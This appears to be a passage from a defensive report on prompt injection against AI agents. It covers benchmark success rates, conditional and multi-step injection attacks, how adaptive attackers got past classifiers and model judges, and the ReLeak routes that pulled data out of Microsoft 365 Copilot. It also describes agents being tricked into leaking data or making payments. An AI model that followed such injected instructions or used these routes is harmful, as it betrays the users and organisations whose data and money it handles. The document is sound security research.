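Here *π* is the probability the model being trained gives a response, and *π*₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the difference counts. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as *g* becomes more likely and *b* less likely.

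The result is a tendency and not a rule because the loss can approach zero but never reach it, so the model still gives *b* some probability. Training also averages the loss over a finite set of examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's response to an attack that resembles none of them. Developers hope the model learns to ignore instructions from untrusted sources in general, and to some extent it does. It may also learn something narrower, such as ignoring sentences that sound like the attacks in the training set.

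### How researchers measure resistance

Many studies use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets working tools and an ordinary task, such as paying a bill. One of the records it reads contains an injection with a different goal, such as sending money to someone else.

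After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated bank or mailbox. If the money has gone to the attacker, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent wrote in its reply. The benchmark's original version combined 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases.

AgentDojo also records how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. This matters because an agent that never used its tools would be useless but still get a perfect security score. Researchers can add new attacks and defences, but a score still depends on which attacks they use.

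Public competitions produce a much wider range of attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran large contests in 2025 and 2026 in which participants tried to make agents break their rules. In the first, participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) covers a later contest limited to indirect injection. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

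Both totals are about 3% of attempts, but this isn't the chance that a typical attack works, because participants repeat and revise their attempts, and some put far more effort into one model or scenario than another. The contests are better evidence that persistent people can find working attacks than of how often an ordinary agent would fail.

### Current figures

With help from model developers and government AI testing bodies in Britain and the United States, Gray Swan built a benchmark from competition attacks that had worked across many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September report on the model's capabilities and safety, gives results for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks try to make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.

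The figures in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 come from an earlier version of the benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces them. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | Version of the test | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
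| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | September | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | September | – | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from other developers in September. Most of the others fell between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts.

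Fable 5.1 failed mainly in tasks where the agent operates a computer through its screen. Its failure rate there was 4.1% at 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use. Tool use is the closest of the three to the work of a typical no-code agent, which reads records and sends email through ready-made connections. If these attacks are representative, an agent running Fable 5.1 would be a far harder target than the agents in the published attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce.

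OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures are for a strong recent model, but not Anthropic's latest.

Schneier still thinks it is impossible to prevent prompt injection in general, but he sees developers getting much better at blocking specific cases. The benchmark's 1,804 attacks are specific cases of this kind.

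### Why the figures are hard to compare

Opus 5 appears twice in the table, and its rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. Before the second test, Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, according to Anthropic, which also began testing with its blocking classifiers on. These changes make it impossible to tell from the two rates whether the model itself changed. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's July result with Fable 5.1's September result has the same problem.

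Even within one version, test conditions differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific protections, but tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include such protections. This could make the Claude models look weaker than they would in use. The Claude models still had general classifiers that detect risky requests about hacking or biology and pass them to an older model. For Fable 5.1, that model was Opus 4.8, which handled 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs.

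This substitution seems to have had little effect. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled (about 0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself (about 0.07%). A figure like 0.1% here reflects only a few successful attacks.

Models that contestants attacked directly in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people wrote the attacks with those models in mind. Anthropic therefore leaves these models out. This is reasonable, but the remaining models then face attacks that nobody adapted to them.

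Resistance also varies with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. In a test with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that a few months later, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model may have been less resistant to injection in coding tasks, or the attacker may have improved.

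TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against injection typed directly into the chat and higher ones against attacks through tools and outside content. The direct-chat result is of little use to a company choosing a model for its email agent, because attacks on that agent would usually arrive in the emails it reads.

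The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The attacks in the September version of Anthropic's browser test came from testing the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. Some still work on those models when additional safeguards are off. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model and safeguards together handle known attacks than of how the model handles an attacker who can adapt to it.

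Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". Its coding and screen-control tests use attackers that revise their attempts, though it notes that these attackers have advantages real ones usually lack. They train directly on the test scenarios and get many tries, whereas an outsider attacking a company's agent doesn't know how the agent's maker configured it and risks detection with each attempt.

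### Instructions that wait for a condition

A model that resists familiar attacks almost perfectly can still do badly on a variation of them. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary injected commands with instructions that take effect only after something else happens. A harmless example would be a line in a complaint telling the agent to add a pancake recipe once the employee asks about delivery dates.

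Researchers made 896 matched pairs of attacks and ran each on seven models in AgentDojo. The attacks in each pair had the same malicious goal, surrounding document and simulated tools, and differed only in whether the instruction was immediate or conditional. In each run, the user first made a harmless request that led the agent to read the document, then sent a second harmless message that met the condition. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the malicious tool request and the simulated system carried it out.

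| Model | Ordinary command | Conditional instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

On five of the seven models, ordinary commands succeeded at most once in 896 cases. Grok-4.20 is one of the safest models in that column but the least safe in the other, with about 300 successful attacks.

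The ordinary command also stayed in the context for the second message, and no model acted on it then, so a second chance alone doesn't explain why the conditional version succeeded. With Grok, nearly all the successful conditional attacks happened at the second message, so the instruction had lain dormant until then. The small Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, often acted as soon as it read the document, which suggests that it follows injected text of either kind fairly indiscriminately.

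Success on Grok varied widely with the kind of condition, from 2.3% for the least effective group to 59.6% for the most effective, ordinary conversational sign-offs. These come when a user is least likely to be checking what the agent does next.

Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that the problem is most serious for capable, well-trained models, because those models otherwise refuse. Grok and Llama-3.1-70B fit this account, but the two Qwen models, which refused ordinary commands just as reliably, also resisted almost all the conditional ones. A buyer therefore can't tell from good scores on familiar attacks whether a model has a hidden weakness.

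The results for SecAlign connect the weakness to training. Without SecAlign, Llama-3.3-70B carried out 27.3% of the conditional instructions. With it, the model carried out none of the ordinary commands but still 11.8% of the conditional ones, always at the second message. By then the injected text was part of the conversation's history, whereas SecAlign had trained the model to distrust it in new tool results. Szczepaniak and colleagues then trained the model further on conditional examples. In a separate run, the rate was 9.6%, compared with 27.5% without any defence. The extra examples helped, but less than one might expect given that the test used the same kind of attack.

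They also tried 30 attacks of each kind on each of nine finished products, mostly coding assistants. Ordinary commands succeeded 0% to 3% of the time, depending on the product, and conditional ones 43% to 83%. These rates are rough estimates because each comes from only 30 attempts. Where the measured rate was 43%, the true rate could be between 27% and 61%, and where it was zero, the true rate could be as high as 11%. Several of the products were running small, fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and a "mini" model from OpenAI.

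The study didn't include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't establish how they would respond. The agents in the main experiment also had a one-line system prompt, with none of the rules a maker would normally write. The attack needs a later event in the same conversation. A chat agent for employees provides one, but an agent that handles a single email and stops may not.

### Attacks spread over many steps

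Many tests check whether an agent will make one forbidden tool request. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests forbidden goals that take a chain of requests. Nearly all of its 120 malicious tasks need at least five tool calls. Individual steps can look like part of a normal workflow, while the complete chain does something the system prompt prohibits, such as moving private data out of the organisation.

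Among seven agents without added defences, the attack's highest success rate was 96.7% of tasks. With a common safety filter, the highest rate was 69.2%, 27.5 points above the best earlier method.

Zhao and colleagues assume an unusually powerful attacker, who is the agent's own user and can also change the descriptions and output of its tools. A customer chatting with the furniture shop's agent can't change its tools. Such control is more plausible if the maker adds a connection from a public directory, because the connection's publisher controls its description and can change it after the maker approves it. The result doesn't contradict Fable 5.1's near-zero rate for tool use, where the attacker controls only some of the content that the agent reads, because Zhao and colleagues studied a stronger attacker and a longer task.

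### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An inbox that accepts email from anyone also accepts a second and a hundredth email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. At *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. At *p* = 0.1%, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and reaching 63% takes about 1,000 attempts. Lowering the rate tenfold therefore means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is substantial extra work if a person writes each email, but little if a program does.

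Attempts are independent if one attempt's failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Published results show that attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one older model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The other rows below use the results already described and VentureBeat's figure for 200 attempts on Opus 4.6.

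| Model | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances in every row, and the gap for Opus 4.5 grows with the number of attempts. This is what one would expect if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of all agents resist every attempt and the other half fail 2% of the time. The average rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent now succeed with probability

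½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

instead of 63%. The average hides the difference between an agent that is safe and one that an attacker will almost certainly break into, given enough time.

Dependence between attempts can also help an attacker who gets replies, as Zenity Labs did from its replica's inbox. The attacker can use them to improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise with each try. But resending the same failed text may add very little, and a company that notices the first few attempts can block the sender.

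Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. Anthropic gives the example of an email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and could affect every agent that summarises it. If those agents run the same model with similar instructions, their results will be strongly correlated. Most such emails may fail everywhere, but one that works may work on a large share of the agents at once.

### Which model an agent runs on

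A maker who reads in a system card that a new Claude or GPT model resists injection can't assume that their no-code agent runs that model. Copilot Studio and Now Assist both offer a choice of model, but a maker without technical experience may leave the default in place.

Resistance to injection can vary widely even within one model family. Schneier notes that in the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three variants. They succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

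Companies can save money by using a smaller model for routine work. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens. An agent that reads 10,000 emails a day, with 5,000 tokens of context for each, would use 50 million input tokens and cost $400 a day, even if it read each context only once and wrote no replies. Sorting invoices rarely requires a model that can do advanced mathematics, but a cheaper model that sorts them well may still follow instructions injected into the emails. Makers who compare models on price and answer quality may never test for this.

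A model's price and age are only rough guides to how well it resists injection. Gemini 3.7 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line, yet it had the best September result of any model not made by Anthropic. In Serpa and colleagues' test of secret-keeping, GPT-5 succeeded but three later versions failed. If a platform's vendor replaces the default model, earlier tests by the agent's maker may no longer describe how the agent behaves.

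## Filters and guardrails around the model, and what they miss

A maker usually can't retrain the model, but the maker or the platform can put checks around it. These interface-level safeguards act on the model's input, output or tool calls. In the furniture shop, one check might screen a complaint before it reaches the agent, and another might examine the refund request before the platform carries it out.

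Vendors usually combine several kinds.

| Safeguard | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Nothing by itself; the model reads it with the rest of the context | Make the model less likely to follow an injection |
| Injection classifier | Incoming text | Flag, remove or block it |
| Language model as judge | Incoming text, or a tool request | Score it as safe or unsafe |
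| Output check | Links and data in what the agent sends | Remove or block them |
| Runtime check | A tool request, with the events that led to it | Allow or block the request |

### Rules in the maker's instructions

The simplest safeguard is an instruction telling the agent to treat emails and forms only as information. No separate software enforces this instruction, so it makes an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail.

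Researchers have tried to make such rules stronger. Spotlighting separates trusted text from outside text with special markers and tells the model what the markers mean. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the AgentDojo benchmark with four fixed sets of attacks. On Llama-3.3-70B, sandwiching cut the average attack success rate from 15.5% to 7.5%, while spotlighting only lowered it to 14.1%. On Gemini 2.5, spotlighting did not help, with a rate of 18.3% compared with 16.9% with no defence.

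### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It takes in a piece of text *x*, such as an email, and produces a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The platform flags or blocks the text if

*s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

where *t* is a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also stops more ordinary mail.

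Microsoft's built-in filters, called prompt shields, look for both direct and indirect injection, according to *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a profile of the platform by the security vendor Adversa AI. The profile rates them low because, in the ShareLeak test, the shield flagged the attack but the agent emailed the data anyway. ServiceNow's injection protection was on but also failed to stop AppOmni's ticket.

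Classifiers learn to recognize injections from past examples, so they can miss one that looks different, such as an instruction phrased as a routine company procedure. With Meta's PromptGuard classifier, He and colleagues measured attack success rates on Gemini of 1.4% for a very well-known style of injection and 19.8% for a less obvious one. The classifier made almost no difference to the first figure, since the rate was 1.5% without any filter. The researchers suspect that developers have already trained recent models on the famous examples.

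Filters can also remove legitimate text, which is just as much of a problem. A real complaint often contains a sentence like "please refund me", and a classifier that deletes it leaves the agent with nothing to work on. PIGuard, one of the stricter classifiers, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 57.6% to 34.8% when no attack was present. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PIGuard and a similar filter from Protect AI reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

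### A second language model as judge

OpenAI released Guardrails, a set of checks for people who build agents, in autumn 2025. According to HEAL Security, its main parts are ordinary software that filters web addresses and detects personal data, and language models that judge whether a message is a jailbreak and whether a tool request fits what the user wanted. Malwarebytes explains that the judging model reads the request and returns a confidence score.

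Unlike a simple classifier, a judge of this kind can compare the agent's next action with the employee's request. If the employee asked for a summary and the agent is about to issue a refund, the judge can detect the mismatch even if nothing in the complaint looked suspicious.

Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer got past these model-based checks, according to McCauley and Schulz (2025), in *Same Model, Different Hat*.

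The judge model is also vulnerable to prompt injection because it has to read the suspicious text in the same context as its instructions. If the judge and the agent run on the same kind of model, the same wording may mislead both.

How much this matters depends on the design. AttriGuard, the defence built by He and colleagues, also relies on language models, and their simulated attacker tried to influence those models directly. The attempts failed, which they attribute to the checking models' short contexts and narrow instructions. An attacker has fewer ways to influence a judge that receives one tool request and one question than an agent with a long history and a dozen tools.

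### Checks on what leaves

With a trusted-link list, the software checks each web address in the agent's output against the approved ones. This fails when the software misreads an address, as in SalesBleed, or when the data leaves by another route, such as email in PipeLeak.

"Data loss prevention" covers two different things on these platforms. The first is a policy that limits which connections agents can use. In Copilot Studio, administrators can block certain connectors, the ready-made links to other services. Adversa AI notes that these policies protect nobody until an administrator sets them up. The second is a scan of outgoing content for confidential material. A scanner can recognise a card number by its format, but it may miss a customer's name or the size of a deal because neither has a distinctive format.

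*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the best result for any safeguard of this kind. It tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an AI attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

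That test used secrets the researchers had planted. Protecting customer records is harder, because the furniture shop's agent has to send people their own delivery addresses. Code that checks only the text of a message can't detect when an address is going to the wrong person.

### Checks on tool requests

Microsoft Defender can check what a Copilot Studio agent is about to do. Before the agent uses a tool, topic or knowledge source, the platform sends Defender an automatic message, called a webhook, with details of the planned step, the results of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the step. If Defender blocks it, the security team gets an alert and administrators can see the block in the agent's activity history.

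Microsoft illustrates the system with the finance agent's malicious invoice and two other scenarios. In one, an employee plants instructions in a shared document to make an agent email out a file that the employee isn't allowed to open. Defender lets the agent read the document but blocks the email. In the other, a stranger questions a public support chatbot to find out what it can do, much as Tenable and Zenity did at the start of their tests. Defender blocks the tool requests that follow.

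These are vendor demonstrations and don't include detection or false-alarm rates. Adversa AI adds that the webhook connection is off by default, so the makers who know least about security are the least likely to have it turned on.

Checking actions has an advantage over checking text because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways but can do harm only through a few tools. This advantage shrinks when a harmful request resembles a normal one. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only change the details of a request the agent would make anyway, and consider the second kind harder to stop. A finance agent is supposed to create payment records, for example, so a record with the wrong bank account looks like ordinary work.

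### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers had reported very low attack success rates for many of these defences, mostly in tests with fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 of the defences with attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12, though most had originally reported rates near zero.

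Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. The table shows results for the defences aimed at prompt injection in agents or at filtering text.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Rules and markers in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% |
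| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares tool requests | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem either. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

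These attackers had advantages that a stranger filling in a web form would lack. The search against the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. They conclude mainly that a good score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of security, and that even a defence that survives adaptive attacks hasn't been proved safe. They still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence.

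### Later tests and a stronger defence

PIGuard has now faced three different adaptive attackers, each time protecting a Gemini 2.5 model.

| Test | What the attacker learned from an attempt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Whether it worked | 4.6% |
| He and colleagues | Also what the defence had blocked and why | 52% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Also the classifier's confidence score | 71% |

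Feedback probably explains some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the tests also used different tasks and numbers of attempts. Its likely effect is a good reason for vendors not to show senders how a filter rated their message. The attacker in the first row is the closest to someone emailing a company's inbox. But the same limited attacker reached 28.0% when PIGuard protected the weaker GPT-4o-mini, up from zero with fixed attacks.

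Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user lets outside text decide more of what the agent does. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything, such as a new address to save. The rate rose to 54.2% when the user handed over the choice of action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection can look like one more item on that list, which leaves a filter that searches for commands with little to detect. A no-code agent with standing instructions to deal with whatever arrives in a mailbox closely resembles this second case.

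AttriGuard tests what caused an agent's request to use a tool. When the agent makes a request, the defence rewrites the outside text to weaken any commands while keeping the facts, then has the model repeat the step. If the model makes a similar request again, the defence allows it. If it doesn't, the outside text probably caused the original request, and the defence blocks it. In the furniture shop example, the defence would block the refund and allow the summary.

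Using a version of Nasr and colleagues' attack method, He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. Attacks succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama-3.3-70B. The rates were 30% and 41% for PromptArmor, which uses a language model to delete injections. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini didn't help the attacker against AttriGuard.

This is the most encouraging result for a safeguard outside the model, though it comes from the defence's developers and a small sample. Every successful attack tried to get the agent to visit a particular website, which could pass for a helpful step in the user's task. He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user lets outside text fully determine the action, which is where Ma and colleagues found filters weakest. The extra run increased the average task time on Gemini from 11 seconds to 32.

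Other 2026 work supports the warning that fixed tests can understate how often attacks succeed. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences for a small model succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) considers it an open question whether defences that check actions would keep their near-zero attack success rates against a strong attacker who knows the rules.

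### ReLeak: three ways past Microsoft's filters

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the latest test of a vendor's combined safeguards, which became public on December 3, 2026. The security company Cato Networks found three zero-click attacks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a ready-made assistant rather than an agent that a maker assembles in Copilot Studio. It answers employees' questions using their email and files.

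All three attacks began with an email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open it. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the assistant retrieved the email and followed the instructions. Microsoft's injection protections failed to block any of the three, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports. The data then left in different ways:

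- Copilot put it in the address of an image, and Microsoft's own Bing service passed it to the attacker's server when the employee's browser loaded the image. Microsoft fixed this on November 15.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file, one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended. The fix came on November 11.
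- Copilot ran code that sent the data directly, from a sandbox that was supposed to have no network access. Microsoft fixed this on September 17.

Two of these routes used Microsoft's own servers, so blocking the employee's computer from contacting unknown sites would not have been enough. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that the Bing route resembled one in SearchLeak, an earlier attack on Copilot that required a click. Microsoft patched SearchLeak before Varonis published it in June 2026, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*.

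The team behind ReLeak had also discovered EchoLeak in 2025, and says "too little progress has been made" since then. Cato sells AI security products, and its report doesn't establish how often such attacks would succeed. But its method was similar to the adaptive tests in the research papers. AI agents, directed by Cato's staff, wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

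Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Agents built in Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaws affected them.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Vendors could make their filters stricter, but ordinary messages vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a company's agent receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On an average day:

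- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9, or about 100

Only about one in 11 flagged messages is an attack, even though the filter is right 99% of the time. If the filter blocks the messages it flags, about 100 customers a day get no answer. If it sends them to an employee, that person reads ten harmless messages for every attack and may soon start approving them without much thought.

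The company can loosen the filter so that it flags, say, only 0.1% of harmless messages but catches 90% of attacks. Everyone notices when false alarms fall from 100 a day to 10, but perhaps nobody notices that missed attacks have risen from one every ten days to one a day. A vendor choosing a default for thousands of customers faces the same incentives, and may prefer to log suspicious messages without stopping them.

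False alarms become more likely when an agent reads several items in one run. If it reads ten harmless records and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. A filter with a low error rate per record can therefore still disrupt a lot of ordinary work.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the guardrails of several platforms. It found that highly sensitive settings often flagged harmless requests, especially code reviews, while some attacks still got through.

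### What filters are good for

Filters are useful mainly because they take little effort to add and make attacks more work. Classifiers need no changes to the model and run quickly. They stop people who copy a known attack from the internet, who may well be the majority of attackers. Someone who wants to get past the filter has to write new text, test it and risk discovery with each attempt. PromptArmor failed against adaptive attackers in 30% of cases on Gemini, but it let through only about 0.5% of fixed attacks there and lowered the task completion rate by only three percentage points.

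For a single attempt, the attacker's chance of success is

*P* = *P*(text passes the filter) × *P*(model follows it, given that it passed)

If a filter stops 90% of attacks and the model follows 5% of those that pass, *P* is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Without the filter, *P* would be 5%, assuming the model still followed attacks at the same rate. For a company that receives mostly crude attacks, this tenfold reduction is a large benefit for little money.

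A filter lowers the chance that malicious text reaches the model, but an attacker who adapts can raise it again. The filter doesn't make the model any harder to mislead with text that gets through. It therefore offers nothing like the guarantee of a parameterised database query.

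## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Filters and training lower the chance that an attacker hijacks an agent. Another approach assumes that some attacks will succeed and limits the harm they can do. In simplified form,

expected loss = *P*(hijack) × loss per hijack

The second factor depends on what the agent can read, change and send. Ordinary software can enforce limits on all three, even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. OpenAI similarly advises companies that authorisation controls have to stay effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

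### Narrower permissions

Suppose the furniture shop's agent handles complaints from a public form. It can read every order, edit customer records and email any address. The shop could narrow this access in several ways:

- The order tool returns one order at a time, and only if the form gives both the order number and the customer's email address.
- The agent can see when a sofa will arrive but not how the customer paid, and it can change a delivery date but not a price.
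- If the agent only answers questions, its connection to the database is read-only.
- Software takes the recipient's address from the order, so the model writes only the message.

These limits work best together. If the shop fixed only the reply's recipient, an attacker could buy a cheap lamp, complain about it, and get the agent to include other customers' records in its reply. If the shop also limited which orders the agent could read, the reply could reveal only the lamp order.

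Restricting which senders can trigger a run, as Zenity advises, also helps, unless an attacker takes over a trusted sender's mailbox.

Limiting an agent to the right tools isn't enough, because an attacker may only need to change a recipient or an amount. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) built a checker that sits between the model and its tools. They tested it on legitimate and unauthorised requests from a simulated bank, tightening its rules one at a time.

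| What the checker verified | Unauthorised requests it let through |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89.3% |
| Also where sensitive values, such as the recipient, came from | 84.5% |
| Also whether the action fitted the current stage of the task | 45.2% |
| Also how often the agent had already used the permission | 6.0% |

The checker accepted every legitimate request at all four levels. The researchers added requests that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier action, so the size of each drop depends partly on the mix of violations they chose. In a separate test with other attacks, removing the checks on values raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

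### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent's permissions also depend on whose login its tools use. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio tools connect to other services with the login of the agent's maker by default. The agent then acts with the maker's access, no matter who is chatting with it.

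For example, a finance manager might build an agent that answers questions about expenses, connect it to the company's shared files and publish it in Teams. The manager can open the payroll folder, so the agent may be able to open it too. A new employee who can't open the folder could ask the agent for its contents. Someone outside the company could try to get them by hiding an instruction in a receipt.

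An agent can use its maker's access only through the tools it has, so Maxwell-Stewart's claim that the agent's "effective reach is the maker's reach" is a little too broad. If none of the tools opens files, a hijacked agent can't read the payroll folder. But the tools can cover email, files, the staff directory and customer databases, and makers who add them one by one may not notice how much access the agent has in total.

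If the agent ran with the user's rights, the new employee would gain no extra access, because the agent could open only what that employee can already open. This would help less against indirect injection. If the finance manager asked the agent to process the receipt, the hidden instruction would still run with the manager's rights, as the instruction in the ticket ran with the administrator's rights in AppOmni's test.

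A run that starts when an email arrives has no user whose rights it could use, so it is better to give it a separate account that can do only what the task requires. For example, a finance agent's account might be able to create invoice records and read one policy file. Maxwell-Stewart likewise recommends replacing makers' logins with identities that have minimal privileges.

Maxwell-Stewart adds that the controls that would contain the damage are all opt-in, including detailed logs of an agent's actions and limits on which connectors it can combine. The interview includes no figures on how many organisations leave them off.

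### Meta's Rule of Two

Makers need a way to tell when a combination of permissions is dangerous. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, offers a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
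- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers changes to records, which can do harm even if no data leaves the company. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as human approval.

A support agent that reads public forms, looks up customer records and sends email has all three. The shop can remove one or add an approval step.

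| Change | What the agent can still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A, the public forms | Look up orders for employees and email customers | Automatic handling of complaints |
| Remove B, the customer records | Answer general questions about returns and opening hours | Answers about a particular order |
| Remove C, email and changes to records | Look up the order and draft a reply for an employee to send | Immediate replies |
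| Keep all three, with approval of each email | Everything, once an employee agrees | Some of the employee's time |

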